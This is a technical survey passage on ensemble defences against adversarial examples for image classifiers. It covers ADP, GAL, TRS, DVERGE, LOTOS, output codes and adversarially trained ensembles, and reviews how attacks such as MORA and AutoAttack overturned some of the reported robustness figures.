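Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels, and on a smoothed copy. If the three predictions differ too much, the system rejects the image. On CIFAR-10, the combined defence appeared easier to beat than colour reduction alone, which is the component in the table. An image that evades the combined defence should usually fool the classifier after colour reduction too, so the 0.95 probably reflects a weak search. Reducing the colour levels removes the gradient, so the attack on that component could find suitable images only by chance.

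The ensemble of specialists, proposed by Abbasi and Gagné in 2017, is closer to an ordinary ensemble. For each digit, one specialist learns only the classes that attacks most often confuse with it, and another learns the remaining classes. A generalist learns all ten. Abbasi and Gagné expected that no attack could fool all the members at once, so an adversarial image would cause disagreement and low confidence. To attack this ensemble, Warren He and colleagues added up a penalty for every member able to output the chosen wrong label, and minimised the total. They obtained unanimous wrong answers for every image.

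The change to the input had to be 81.2% larger to fool the ensemble than to fool a single network. Each label is covered by the generalist and one specialist from each of the ten pairs, so the attacker had to fool eleven networks. If their gradients had been at right angles, the change would have had to be 3.3 times as large as for a single network. The observed factor of 1.8 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.24 between gradients. The true gain may be smaller, because the attack on the ensemble had to reach a randomly chosen label, while the figure for a single network appears to come from attacks that accepted any wrong label, which is easier.

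Separate groups developed the three detectors, and the combined system rejected an image if any one of them flagged it. Two were classifiers trained to recognise adversarial images, one from the pixels and one from the network's inner layers. The third, a density estimate, measured how unusual an image looked in the network's last hidden layer. He et al. suspected that transfer between detectors made the attacker's task easier, so they measured how often examples made to evade one detector also evaded another. Examples made to evade either trained detector evaded the other 43% to 51% of the time and the density estimate 92% to 96% of the time. Examples made to evade the density estimate evaded the trained detectors only 18% to 21% of the time.

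These low transfer rates did not protect the ensemble. A transfer test assumes that the attacker ignores the other members, but an attacker who knows about them can search for an example that fools them all. The results of Strauss and colleagues and of He and colleagues are compatible because an example made for one member often fails against the others, while a slightly larger change fools every member.

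He and colleagues tested small collections of defences, but *ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three are too few and that many diverse weak defences complement one another. It trains each classifier on a differently transformed version of the data, applies the same transformation to each new image, and combines the outputs. In the linear model, however, even a hundred members with gradients at right angles raise the required perturbation only tenfold, and if the cosine between each pair of gradients is 0.1, they raise it about threefold. Adding members therefore helps little unless their gradients also become less alike. Some training methods try to achieve this by penalising similar gradients directly.

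## Training members to fail on different inputs

Separately trained networks share many weaknesses, so several groups have added a term to the training loss that rewards members for differing in their wrong answers, their gradients, the fragile features they rely on, or the task they are trained on, depending on the method.

Such a term can help against transfer attacks without helping against white-box ones, since low transfer between members did not protect the combined defences that He and colleagues attacked. ADP and output codes were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. GAL was a defence against transfer attacks, and the gains reported for LOTOS are also against these attacks.

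### Different wrong answers

Adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP, which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2019, leaves the members free to agree on the correct class but pushes them to disagree about the other classes. If an attack then fools several members, they should pick different wrong labels, and the correct class may still have the highest average. The training loss is

$$L_{\text{ADP}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(-\log q_{i,y}\big) - \alpha\,H(\bar q) - \beta \log V^2$$

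Here $H(\bar q)$ is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is high when the ensemble spreads probability over many classes. $V$ is the volume that the members' probability vectors span after the leading class is removed from each and the resulting vectors are scaled to length 1.

Suppose two members both recognise a cat, but one gives 8% to dog and 2% to fox, and the other gives the reverse. Their scaled vectors have a cosine of 0.47, so $V^2 = 1 - 0.47^2 = 0.78$. If both gave 8% to dog and 2% to fox, the volume would be zero and its logarithm minus infinity, so the loss strongly discourages identical rankings. With ten classes, at most nine members can span a non-zero volume.

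According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the original tests of ADP used white-box attacks, including the one-step attack and PGD. The strongest ensemble kept 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 (about 2.6 on the 0-to-255 scale).

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) doubted this result in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and found ways around all of them, including three ensembles: ADP, output codes, and EMPIR, which combines networks of different numerical precision. Nothing in ADP's loss seemed likely to hide gradients, so they suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. They thought it improbable that ADP had beaten a state-of-the-art adversarially trained network, as it apparently had by 30.4% to 27.8% at a budget of 0.02. PGD with a random start had also done less damage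 than the same attack started from the original image, although a random start usually helps the attack.

The step size may explain the weak PGD results. The attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could move each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. A pixel that started at its original value could just reach the limit, but one that the random start had shifted by $-\varepsilon$ could only return to its original value, even if the strongest attack required a shift of $+\varepsilon$.

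Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, found that a three-member ADP ensemble was much less robust to longer attacks than reported. Its reported accuracy was 29.12% at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Ordinary PGD with five random starts of 100 steps each reduced this to 5.98%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0.98%.

### Different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced gradient alignment loss, or GAL, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019). It directly targets the cosine between members' gradients, which in a linear model determines how much an ensemble gains under attack. If $g_i$ is the gradient of member $i$'s loss with respect to the pixels, the training loss has the form

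$$L_{\text{GAL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(-\log q_{i,y}\big) + \lambda\,R, \qquad \cos_{ij} = \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

where the penalty $R$ rises with the cosines $\cos_{ij}$ of all pairs of members. An attacker who follows one member's gradient should then do little harm to the others.

GAL measures the gradients at the training images, but an attacker takes many steps away from the image and recomputes the gradient after each one. Two gradients can be at right angles at the start and point the same way a few steps later. Transferability reduced smooth training, or TRS, which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, therefore adds a second penalty that keeps each member's gradient from changing quickly. It aims for a small constant $\kappa$ such that

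$$\|g_i(x) - g_i(x')\| \le \kappa\,\|x - x'\|$$

for nearby images $x$ and $x'$. With a small $\kappa$, gradients that are misaligned at the original image stay misaligned over more of the attacker's path.

### Different fragile features

DVERGE, which another group led by Yang proposed in 2020, has each member learn from the other members' weaknesses. An adversarial example $x'_j$ made against member $j$ contains patterns that member $j$ relies on and that an attacker can easily reverse. DVERGE trains the other members to classify it correctly. In outline, the loss of member $i$ is

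$$L_i = \sum_{j\ne i} -\log q_{i,y}(x'_j)$$

In DVERGE, each member learns to ignore the patterns that mislead the others, whereas in ordinary adversarial training each network learns from attacks on itself. A DVERGE member may stay vulnerable to attacks on its own features as long as the other members don't share them. The design therefore defends better against an attacker who targets one member at a time than against one who targets all of them.

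### Different tasks

Error-correcting output codes, which Verma and Swami applied to this problem in 2019, give every member a different question. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and member $i$ learns to predict the $i$-th digit. The ensemble then chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs. For example, seven members could distinguish four classes like this:

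| Class | Member 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fox | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hare | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Member 1 separates cats from the rest, while member 5 separates cats and dogs from foxes and hares. Any two codewords differ in four digits, so the ensemble still answers correctly if one member is wrong. An attacker who wants the ensemble to classify a cat as a dog has to change three of the first four digits. Verma and Swami hoped that adversarial examples would not transfer between members with such different tasks.

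Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. They concluded that their results did not indicate gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues took the 40% figure as a clear sign of gradient masking. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart.

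The cause was a numerically unstable calculation in the code. It passed each member's output through a sigmoid function, which maps it to between 0 and 1, then took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm for the loss. With an output of 20, for instance, the sigmoid is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and its gradient becomes zero.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between class scores. This alone reduced accuracy at 0.031 to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately, with five random starts per class, and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the ensemble at any step, not just the last. Accuracy fell below 5%. The codes had not prevented a joint attack, and most of the reported robustness came from the way the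 code combined the members' outputs.

Philippon and Gagné reported a partial recovery for output codes in 2023.

### Why standard attacks stall

Even correctly implemented attacks can make slow progress against members trained to differ. Yu and colleagues give two reasons. Averaging probabilities hides the gradients of confident members, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, so their sum may help little against any one member.

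The two problems can combine. Suppose an attack on a photograph of a cat has already fooled two of three members:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Member 2 | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Member 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average | **35.3%** | 33.0% | 31.7% |

The ensemble is still right because the two fooled members chose different wrong labels, which is the aim of ADP. Weakening member 3 slightly would be enough to finish the attack. But the gradient of the combined loss with respect to a member's correct-class logit is proportional to $q_{i,y}(1-q_{i,y})$, which is 0.0099 for member 1, 0.0475 for member 2 and 0.0010 for member 3. Members 1 and 2, which are already wrong, together have about 57 times as much influence on the next step as member 3.

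MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, changes these weights. With averaged probabilities, the weight of a member that is still right is

$$b_i = \frac{1}{M}\,q_{i,r}\,\big(1 + q_{i,y} - q_{i,r}\big)$$

where $r$ is the wrong class with the highest probability. A member that is already wrong gets a weight of zero. The formula measures how much the ensemble's lead for the correct class would shrink if the attacker reduced that member's lead a little. A member that gives 50% to the correct class and 40% to its rival gets about 44 times the weight of a member that gives them 99% and 0.5%, so the attack concentrates on members near a change of mind.

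MORA then takes the weighted sum of the members' logits and the ensemble's own output, divides each by its current gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and mixes the results. The division keeps the loss from flattening out. With two classes and a gap of 10, the slope of the cross-entropy is about 0.00005. After the division, the gap is 1 and the slope is 0.27. In the example with the cat, member 3 would be the only member with any weight, though a small one, and the division would restore its gradient.

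Yu and colleagues tested four defences on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01. All of these ensembles averaged probabilities. The MORA figures come from a version that also aims at each wrong class in turn:

| Defence | Members | Clean | Reported | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.88% | 29.12% | 5.98% | 0.98% | 0.34% |
| ADP | 8 | 93.48% | 20.20% | 9.22% | 3.94% | 1.32% |
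| GAL | 3 | 89.41% | 19.48% | 8.13% | 0.85% | 0.51% |
| GAL | 8 | 92.45% | 56.31% | 53.39% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.99% | 47.42% | 44.49% | 30.58% | 25.26% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.65% | 59.63% | 59.13% | 56.71% | 55.57% |
| TRS | 3 | 70.02% | 19.71% | 14.01% | 8.46% | 7.60% |
| TRS | 8 | 73.01% | 23.64% | 18.02% | 16.51% | 15.64% |

ADP and the three-member GAL ensemble lost nearly all their robustness. With eight members, GAL's robust accuracy was still 27.44%, ten percentage points below the AutoAttack result. DVERGE with eight members lost almost no robustness, so not every claim failed under stronger attacks at this small budget. Yu and colleagues trained the TRS ensembles themselves because no trained models were available. Those ensembles had unusually low clean accuracy, so their results may not represent TRS at its best.

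MORA needed at most 1,400 steps per image, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack. To test whether the reweighting mattered, Yu and colleagues removed it and kept everything else. The reduced attack was faster at first but improved little after about ten steps, while the full version kept finding adversarial examples.

### Apparent robustness from the combination rule

The same members can look more or less robust depending on how the ensemble combines them. Yu and colleagues repeated their attacks with majority votes, which they approximated with a steep softmax to get gradients, and with averaged logits. The three-member ensembles show the effect:

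| | Average probability | Majority vote | Average logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, PGD | 5.98% | 9.32% | 0.87% |
| ADP, MORA | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0.21% |
| DVERGE, PGD | 44.49% | 31.48% | 37.99% |
| DVERGE, MORA | 25.26% | 22.91% | 36.84% |

Under PGD, a DVERGE ensemble appears more robust when its members' probabilities are averaged, but the MORA attack shows that averaging their logits is better by more than 11 points. PGD had overestimated accuracy under attack by 19 points for averaged probabilities and only about one point for averaged logits, because averaging logits leaves intact the gradients of confident members, which PGD relies on.

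Voting was the least robust rule for most of the ensembles, even though an attacker has to fool more members under voting than under averaging. With eight members, fooling three was usually enough when probabilities were averaged, and fooling two was usually enough when logits were averaged. The number of members an attacker has to fool is therefore a poor guide to how hard the attack is, because fooling a few members by a wide margin can take a larger perturbation than fooling half of them narrowly.

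### Results at the usual budget

Tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow a budget of about 0.03, three times as much as in those experiments. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, tested eight-member ensembles at 0.03. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, used 0.031 and trained the members on adversarial examples in addition to each method's diversity term. The accuracies under AutoAttack were:

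| | Guo and colleagues | Li and colleagues, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| GAL | 0.00% | 34.70% |
| ADP | 0.00% | 36.05% |
| DVERGE | 1.75% | 44.27% |
| TRS | 32.59% | 39.06% |

DVERGE's robustness at 0.01 was almost gone at 0.03. This fits the modest gain that the linear model predicts from diverse gradients. The two studies used different training settings, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But Guo and colleagues found the same jump within their own experiments, where adding adversarial training to ADP raised its accuracy from zero to 42.17%.

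TRS is the exception in the left column, and its results are hard to reconcile. Guo and colleagues' TRS ensemble was twice as accurate at an attack budget of 0.03 as Yu and colleagues' was at 0.01, even though a larger budget cannot weaken the strongest possible attack. The two groups must have trained very different models. Guo and colleagues count TRS among the methods that use adversarial training, which would explain much of its robustness in their test.

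AutoAttack reduced accuracy more than MORA did for every CIFAR-10 ensemble that Guo and colleagues tested, usually by about a percentage point or less but in one case by more than eight. MORA's advantage therefore depends on the model, and a careful evaluation would run both attacks.

### What gradient similarity leaves out

GAL measures diversity by the cosine between the members' gradients. Guo and colleagues asked what makes up an ensemble's diversity under attack, defined as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. They proved that calculating this diversity exactly is NP-hard even for two networks, so no efficient method is known for all cases. They therefore assumed, as GAL implicitly does, that each member's output changes linearly with the perturbation.

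Take members with a single output $f_j$, gradient $g_j$ and squared loss. The worst perturbation then gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(f_j(x+\delta)-y\big)^2 \approx \big(|f_j-y| + \varepsilon\|g_j\|_*\big)^2$$

where $\|g_j\|_*$ is the Euclidean length of the gradient for an $\ell_2$ budget and the sum of its absolute values for an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The same formula holds for the ensemble, with the average output $\bar f$ and the average gradient $\bar g$. Expanding both squares and subtracting gives

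$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - P - C - G$$

with

$$P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j-\bar f)^2$$

$$C = 2\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j |f_j-y|\,\|g_j\|_* - |\bar f-y|\,\|\bar g\|_*\Big)$$

$$G = \varepsilon^2\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \|g_j\|_*^2 - \|\bar g\|_*^2\Big)$$

$P$ is prediction diversity, the same ambiguity as on clean data. $G$ is gradient diversity, and $C$ is cross diversity, which depends on both errors and gradients. With no perturbation, only $P$ remains. $C$ grows in proportion to the perturbation budget and $G$ with its square, so disagreement on clean images matters less as the budget grows. For cross-entropy with two classes, Guo and colleagues derived a similar formula with gradient and cross diversity but no separate term for predictions.

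Reducing the cosines tends to raise $G$, but the lengths of the gradients also matter. Suppose two members are exactly right on a clean input, the $\ell_2$ budget is 1, and the cosine between their gradients is 0.5. If both gradients have length 5, the members' average loss under attack is 25 and the ensemble's loss is 18.75. If the lengths are 7 and 1, the average loss is still 25, but the ensemble's loss is 14.25. Guo and colleagues constructed a similar pair of ensembles, with equal cosines and equal average losses but ensemble losses of 8 and about 7.2.

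A method that controls only the cosines may also do harm by making the individual members more fragile, which raises the average loss, or by reducing $C$. $C$ can even be negative, for example if one member has a large error and a flat gradient while another has no error and a steep gradient.

Their experiment with real networks is less convincing on this point. As they increased the number of members from 2 to 12, the ensemble's loss under attack kept falling, while the average cosine and the members' average loss hardly changed. They concluded that the cosine alone cannot describe diversity, but the gradient-cosine model predicts the same decline, because at a constant cosine more of the members' gradients cancel in a larger ensemble.

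Guo and colleagues used the theory to design AdvEOAP, which combines adversarial training with an ADP-like penalty on the members' predictions for adversarial examples instead of clean ones. It reached 47.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They attribute its advantage over GAL and TRS to those methods' reliance on cosines, but GAL had no adversarial training, which could also explain its lower accuracy. When they removed the penalty from AdvEOAP, accuracy under a strong version of PGD fell only from 52.00% to 50.83%.

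Adversarial training with the original ADP penalty reached 44.19% under that attack, nearly seven points lower than AdvEOAP without any penalty. If the other training settings were the same, encouraging disagreement on clean images made the ensemble weaker.

### Smoother members share more adversarial examples

A network is harder to fool if its output changes slowly with its input. The output changes by at most the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ times the change in the input. Developers can control $L$ by limiting how much each layer can stretch any input. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) studied how such a limit affects an ensemble.

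Researchers expected smoother members to share more adversarial examples. If two networks' losses each have Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ changes each loss by at most $L\varepsilon$. On an adversarial example made for the first network, the gap between the two losses can be at most $2L\varepsilon$ larger than on the clean image. A smaller $L$ therefore limits how differently the two losses can change. This does not prove that attacks transfer more often, because both losses might stay low, so the researchers measured how often attacks transfer.

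In sets of three ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, progressively tighter limits made the individual networks more robust, but adversarial examples made against one network also fooled the others more often. This transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on one network that also fool a second, counting only images that both had classified correctly.

This definition may account for part of the increase. Smooth networks resist most attacks, and the images on which attacks still succeed are probably hard for any network. A second network would then fail on a larger share of these images even if the two networks shared no more weaknesses than before.

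The finding does not necessarily conflict with TRS, which uses smoothness to reduce transfer. TRS limits how fast the gradient changes, while the limit on the layers studied here restricts the gradient's size. TRS also pushes the gradients apart, which the limit on the layers does not do.

LOTOS adds a penalty to do this. Let $A$ and $B$ be the matrices of corresponding layers in two members, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the input directions that each stretches most. In its simplest form, the penalty for this pair of layers is

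$$S = \|A v_B\| + \|B v_A\|$$

The LOTOS penalty compares a layer from one member with a layer from another, and it is zero when neither layer responds to the direction to which the other is most sensitive. A change that strongly affects one member then has little effect on the other, at least at that layer. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone worked about as well as applying it to all convolutional layers, so LOTOS can also combine networks of different architectures.

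The transfer rate between members dropped substantially, although each member became somewhat less robust than with the limit alone. To test whole ensembles, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues made adversarial examples against separately trained networks and tried them on the ensemble. One such test on CIFAR-10 varied the number of members:

| Accuracy under transfer attack | Ordinary training | Limited layers | LOTOS |
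|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 16.1% | 26.2% | |
| 3 members | 16.4% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 9 members | 17.0% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

Against attacks built on a separate network, nine networks trained without the LOTOS penalty did hardly better than one, but additional members helped when the penalty was used. Attacks from a separate network are a harder test than the attacks on a single member that Strauss and colleagues used, because a weakness that a separate network shares with one member is likely to be common to all of them.

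The benefit was smaller in the main comparison, which also used three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under transfer attack was 30.3% with ordinary training, 35.2% with limited layers and 36.3% with LOTOS, so most of LOTOS's gain came from limiting the layers. Adding LOTOS to TRS raised accuracy under attack from 30.8% to 41.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under attack from 12.3% to 20.7% but lowered clean accuracy by six points.

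All these gains were measured on adversarial images made to fool other networks. A white-box attack on all nine members at once could lower accuracy much more.

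## Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes each member of an ensemble more robust to attack but less accurate on unaltered images. Combining several of these members can recover part of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation budget, the ensemble methods GAL, ADP and DVERGE kept almost no accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training, and 35% to 44% with it.

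### The cost in clean accuracy

Saligrama and Leclerc measured how much adversarial training with $\ell_2$ attacks lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 had 94.64% clean accuracy after ordinary training, 92.86% after adversarial training at a budget of 0.22, and 88.30% at a budget of 0.5. A larger budget makes the network use fewer of the fragile patterns that help it classify clean images.

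Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that for some data this loss is unavoidable. In their artificial dataset, one feature matches the class with probability $p$, and the attacker can't reverse it. Many other features are individually weak but very accurate in combination, and the attacker can reverse them all. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, restate the result: a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

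$$\frac{\delta\,p}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 0.95, a classifier that gets 99% of clean inputs right can get at most 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the robust feature gets 95% right in both cases. Photographs don't necessarily follow this pattern, but the measurements on CIFAR-10 show a similar, much milder trade-off.

### Weaker training and more members

Saligrama and Leclerc expected averaging to add robustness because the loss of an ensemble under attack is at most the average loss of its members. They could then train each member with a smaller perturbation budget, which reduces clean accuracy less, and rely on averaging to make up for the lost robustness.

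| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Budget 0.22 | Budget 0.35 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained at 0.5 | 88.30% | 81.31% | 78.11% | 68.73% |
| One network trained at 0.22 | 92.86% | 81.24% | 71.71% | 59.47% |
| Eight networks trained at 0.22 | 93.95% | 83.95% | 78.92% | 68.79% |

The ensemble of eight networks matches the robustness of the single network trained at 0.5, and its clean accuracy is 5.65 points higher. The smaller training budget accounts for 4.56 points of that gain and averaging for only 1.09. Averaging mainly improves robustness. It raises accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.5 by 9.32 points, almost exactly the amount lost through weaker training.

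The linear model of gradients fits these figures fairly well. By interpolation, a single network trained at 0.22 would have 68.79% accuracy at a budget of about 0.39. The ensemble has the same accuracy at 0.5, so an attacker needs a perturbation about 1.3 times as large. Under this model, eight members give that factor if the cosine between their gradients is about 0.5, although some of the gain may come from the ensemble's better clean accuracy. The same factor hardly helped undefended networks, but the accuracy of adversarially trained networks has only partly fallen at a budget of 0.5, so it keeps many more images correctly classified.

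Saligrama and Leclerc also varied the number of members, this time training all of them at 0.5:

| Members | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.30% | 88.92% | 89.07% | 89.36% | 89.28% | 89.18% |
| Accuracy at budget 0.5 | 68.73% | 71.19% | 72.53% | 73.08% | 73.34% | 73.37% |

Going from one member to two adds 2.46 points of robust accuracy, while going from eight to sixteen adds only 0.29. Clean accuracy rises by about one point at most. Ensembling networks trained at the full budget therefore mainly improves robustness, and reducing the training budget gives up some of that robustness for higher clean accuracy.

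Eight ensemble members trained at an attack strength of 0.22 were estimated to be equivalent to one network trained at 0.5, and eight trained at 0.5 to one trained at 0.88. The ratio between the two strengths falls from 2.3 to 1.8, so averaging makes up for a smaller relative difference in training strength as the attacks get larger.

They also averaged accuracy over attack budgets from 0 to 0.5 and obtained 0.781 for the eight networks and 0.767 for the single one. The accuracies at 0.22, 0.35 and 0.5 are enough to reproduce these averages, so the averages leave out the clean accuracy, where the ensemble has its largest advantage. Including it and joining the four points with straight lines gives averages of 0.825 for the eight networks and 0.801 for the single one.

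Saligrama and Leclerc tested the ensemble only against PGD with its default number of steps, and AutoAttack or an attack adapted to ensembles might find more adversarial examples. They reported the best configuration from five runs, which tends to overstate performance. Each prediction by the ensemble also takes eight times the computation of one ResNet-18, and they did not compare the ensemble with a single network eight times the size.

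### Attacking the whole ensemble during training

Each of those eight networks trained on attacks against itself. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) instead treated the ensemble as one network. At each training step, they ran seven iterations of a gradient attack against the average of the members' probabilities, then adjusted all the weights to reduce the loss of that average on both the clean and the altered images. This is end-to-end joint training with adversarial examples added.

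They used wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and made both of the comparisons that Saligrama and Leclerc's results lack:

| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after 500 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 84% | 44% |
| One network of about twice the size | 85% | 47% |
| Two networks trained separately | | 47% |
| Two networks trained as a unit | **87%** | **52%** |

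Two separately trained networks were no more robust than one large network, but training the pair as a unit raised accuracy under attack by five points. The tests needed 500 steps of PGD because shorter attacks can overstate robustness. An ensemble of two networks without adversarial training had 38% accuracy after 20 steps but only 2% after 500.

The result is surprising because joint training usually makes ensembles of large networks worse on clean data. One possible explanation is that adversarial training is much harder than training on clean images. The network has to give the right label throughout a region around each image, and a wide ResNet that easily fits the clean training images may be too small to do so. It would then resemble the tiny networks of Webb and colleagues, which gained from joint training because none of them could fit the data alone.

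The members of a jointly trained ensemble of four did depend heavily on one another. Grefenstette and colleagues tested each one separately with their strongest attack, doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
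| Ensemble, averaged probabilities | 87.6% | 49.7% |
| Ensemble, averaged logits | 86.4% | 48.7% |

The ensemble is 5.8 points more robust than its best member. None of the four members were trained to work alone, so this is not the gain over a network that a developer would otherwise use. By coincidence, the best member is about as robust as the separately trained single network in the previous table. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that members may be more confident on the images where they are robust, and so carry more weight in the average when they are right.

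The last row shows results for averaged logits, as a check on whether averaging probabilities had masked the gradients. The two results are close, so masking probably explains little of the robustness. The strongest attack on the averaged probabilities followed the members' average loss, measured by the gap between logits. These tests predate attacks such as AutoAttack and MORA.

More members brought little further benefit. After 20 steps of PGD, ensembles of two and four both had 52% accuracy.

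### Own losses, shared attacks

*Strength in Numbers* changed both the attacks and the loss used in separate training, so that the attacks targeted the whole ensemble and the loss measured the combined prediction. The baseline in the 2025 study by Li and colleagues changes only the attack. Three ResNet-20s, which are very small networks, train on adversarial examples made against their average, but each minimises its own loss.

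This simple baseline had 85.51% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.36% after 20 steps of PGD, compared with 51.44% after PGD for the best of six published ensemble methods in the same study. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ADP, GAL and TRS partly to the members sharing one optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. This is doubtful because Adam, the optimiser they used, scales each weight's update separately, so sharing it makes no difference to networks with no weights in common. The diversity terms or the different training settings are more likely causes.

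Li and colleagues added two terms to the baseline to make what they call collaborative ensemble adversarial training, or CEAT. It gives extra weight to images on which the other members disagree, since one more member can decide the ensemble's answer there. Let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the probabilities that members $b$ and $c$ give to the correct class, $f_a$ the output of member $a$, and $\tilde x$ the altered version of image $x$. The loss for member $a$ is

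$$L_a = -\log h_a(\tilde x) + \lambda\, e^{\lambda|h_b(x)-h_c(x)|}\,\|f_a(x)-y\|^2 + \mu\, e^{\mu|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\,\|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\|^2$$

where $y$ in the middle term stands for the correct answer written as a vector. That term encourages correct answers on clean images, and the last one penalises member $a$ for changing its output under attack. With $\mu = 5$, an altered image to which $b$ gives 0.9 and $c$ gives 0.2 has an exponential weight of 33. If both give 0.9, the weight is 1.

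With $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 5$, CEAT reached 85.74% clean accuracy and 51.75% under AutoAttack. Swapping the two values raised clean accuracy to 89.14% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.74%, so the method can be tuned to favour either. On CIFAR-100, CEAT reached 27.72% under AutoAttack, compared with 22.32% for the best earlier method. An ensemble of four ResNet-20s and an ensemble of three networks with different depths each reached about 53% on CIFAR-10.

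Weighting by disagreement contributes little. An unweighted penalty on changes under attack raised accuracy under PGD from 56.36% to 59.74%, and adding the weights raised it to 60.48%. The term for clean images then lowered accuracy under PGD to 59.25% but restored accuracy on clean images. The baseline already had most of the robustness, and most of the rest came from the unweighted penalty, which would also work for a single network. Li and colleagues measured these contributions only under PGD and a variant of it with momentum, both of which found fewer adversarial examples against CEAT than AutoAttack did.

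Adding the two terms to the six earlier methods made all of them more robust, but the best, FASTEN, reached only 48.57% under AutoAttack, about three points below CEAT. FASTEN used the same optimiser settings as CEAT but trained its members on attacks against each one separately, which suggests that the choice of attack target matters.

### Assigning adversarial examples to members

CEAT trains every member on every adversarial example, whereas Deng and Mu's interactive global adversarial training (iGAT) gives each example to only one member. iGAT starts from an ensemble already trained with another method. It attacks the whole ensemble with PGD, then ranks the members by the probability they give to the correct class of each altered image. With eight members, the highest-ranked one receives the image about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on. Whenever the ensemble is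 wrong, an extra penalty discourages the most confident mistake of any member.

The members therefore specialise in attacks that they already handle relatively well. Deng and Mu justify this with a theorem about pairs of similar inputs from different classes. Adversarial training makes a network's output change slowly as the input changes, so the network tends to give both inputs in such a pair the same label. Suppose the pair is an image of a cat and an image of a dog. Network A labels both as cat, with a probability of 70% for the cat image and 55% for the dog image. Network B labels both as dog, with 70% for the dog image and 55% for the cat image. Each network is wrong on one image, but their average gives the correct class 57.5% on both, so the ensemble labels both correctly.

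The example works because each network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The theorem also assumes this, and requires the pattern to occur with a probability of at least 42.5%. It shows that under these conditions, two networks have a lower expected error than one on such pairs. Deng and Mu proved it only for two plain fully connected networks, and it doesn't cover other data.

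They tested iGAT on ensembles of eight ResNet-20s with a budget of 8/255. The gains on CIFAR-10 depended greatly on the starting method:

| Starting method | Clean, before and after | AutoAttack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.14% → 84.96% | 35.53% → 40.36% |
| DVERGE | 85.12% → 85.48% | 39.20% → 39.48% |
| CLDL | 84.15% → 85.05% | 37.04% → 37.14% |
| Synergy-of-Experts | 82.19% → 81.05% | 32.68% → 34.50% |

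CLDL promotes diversity through both predictions and gradients. The "up to 17%" improvement in Deng and Mu's abstract is a relative gain for ADP under PGD, equal to 6.6 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, no method raised accuracy by more than 1.4 points, and CLDL lowered it by more than a point.

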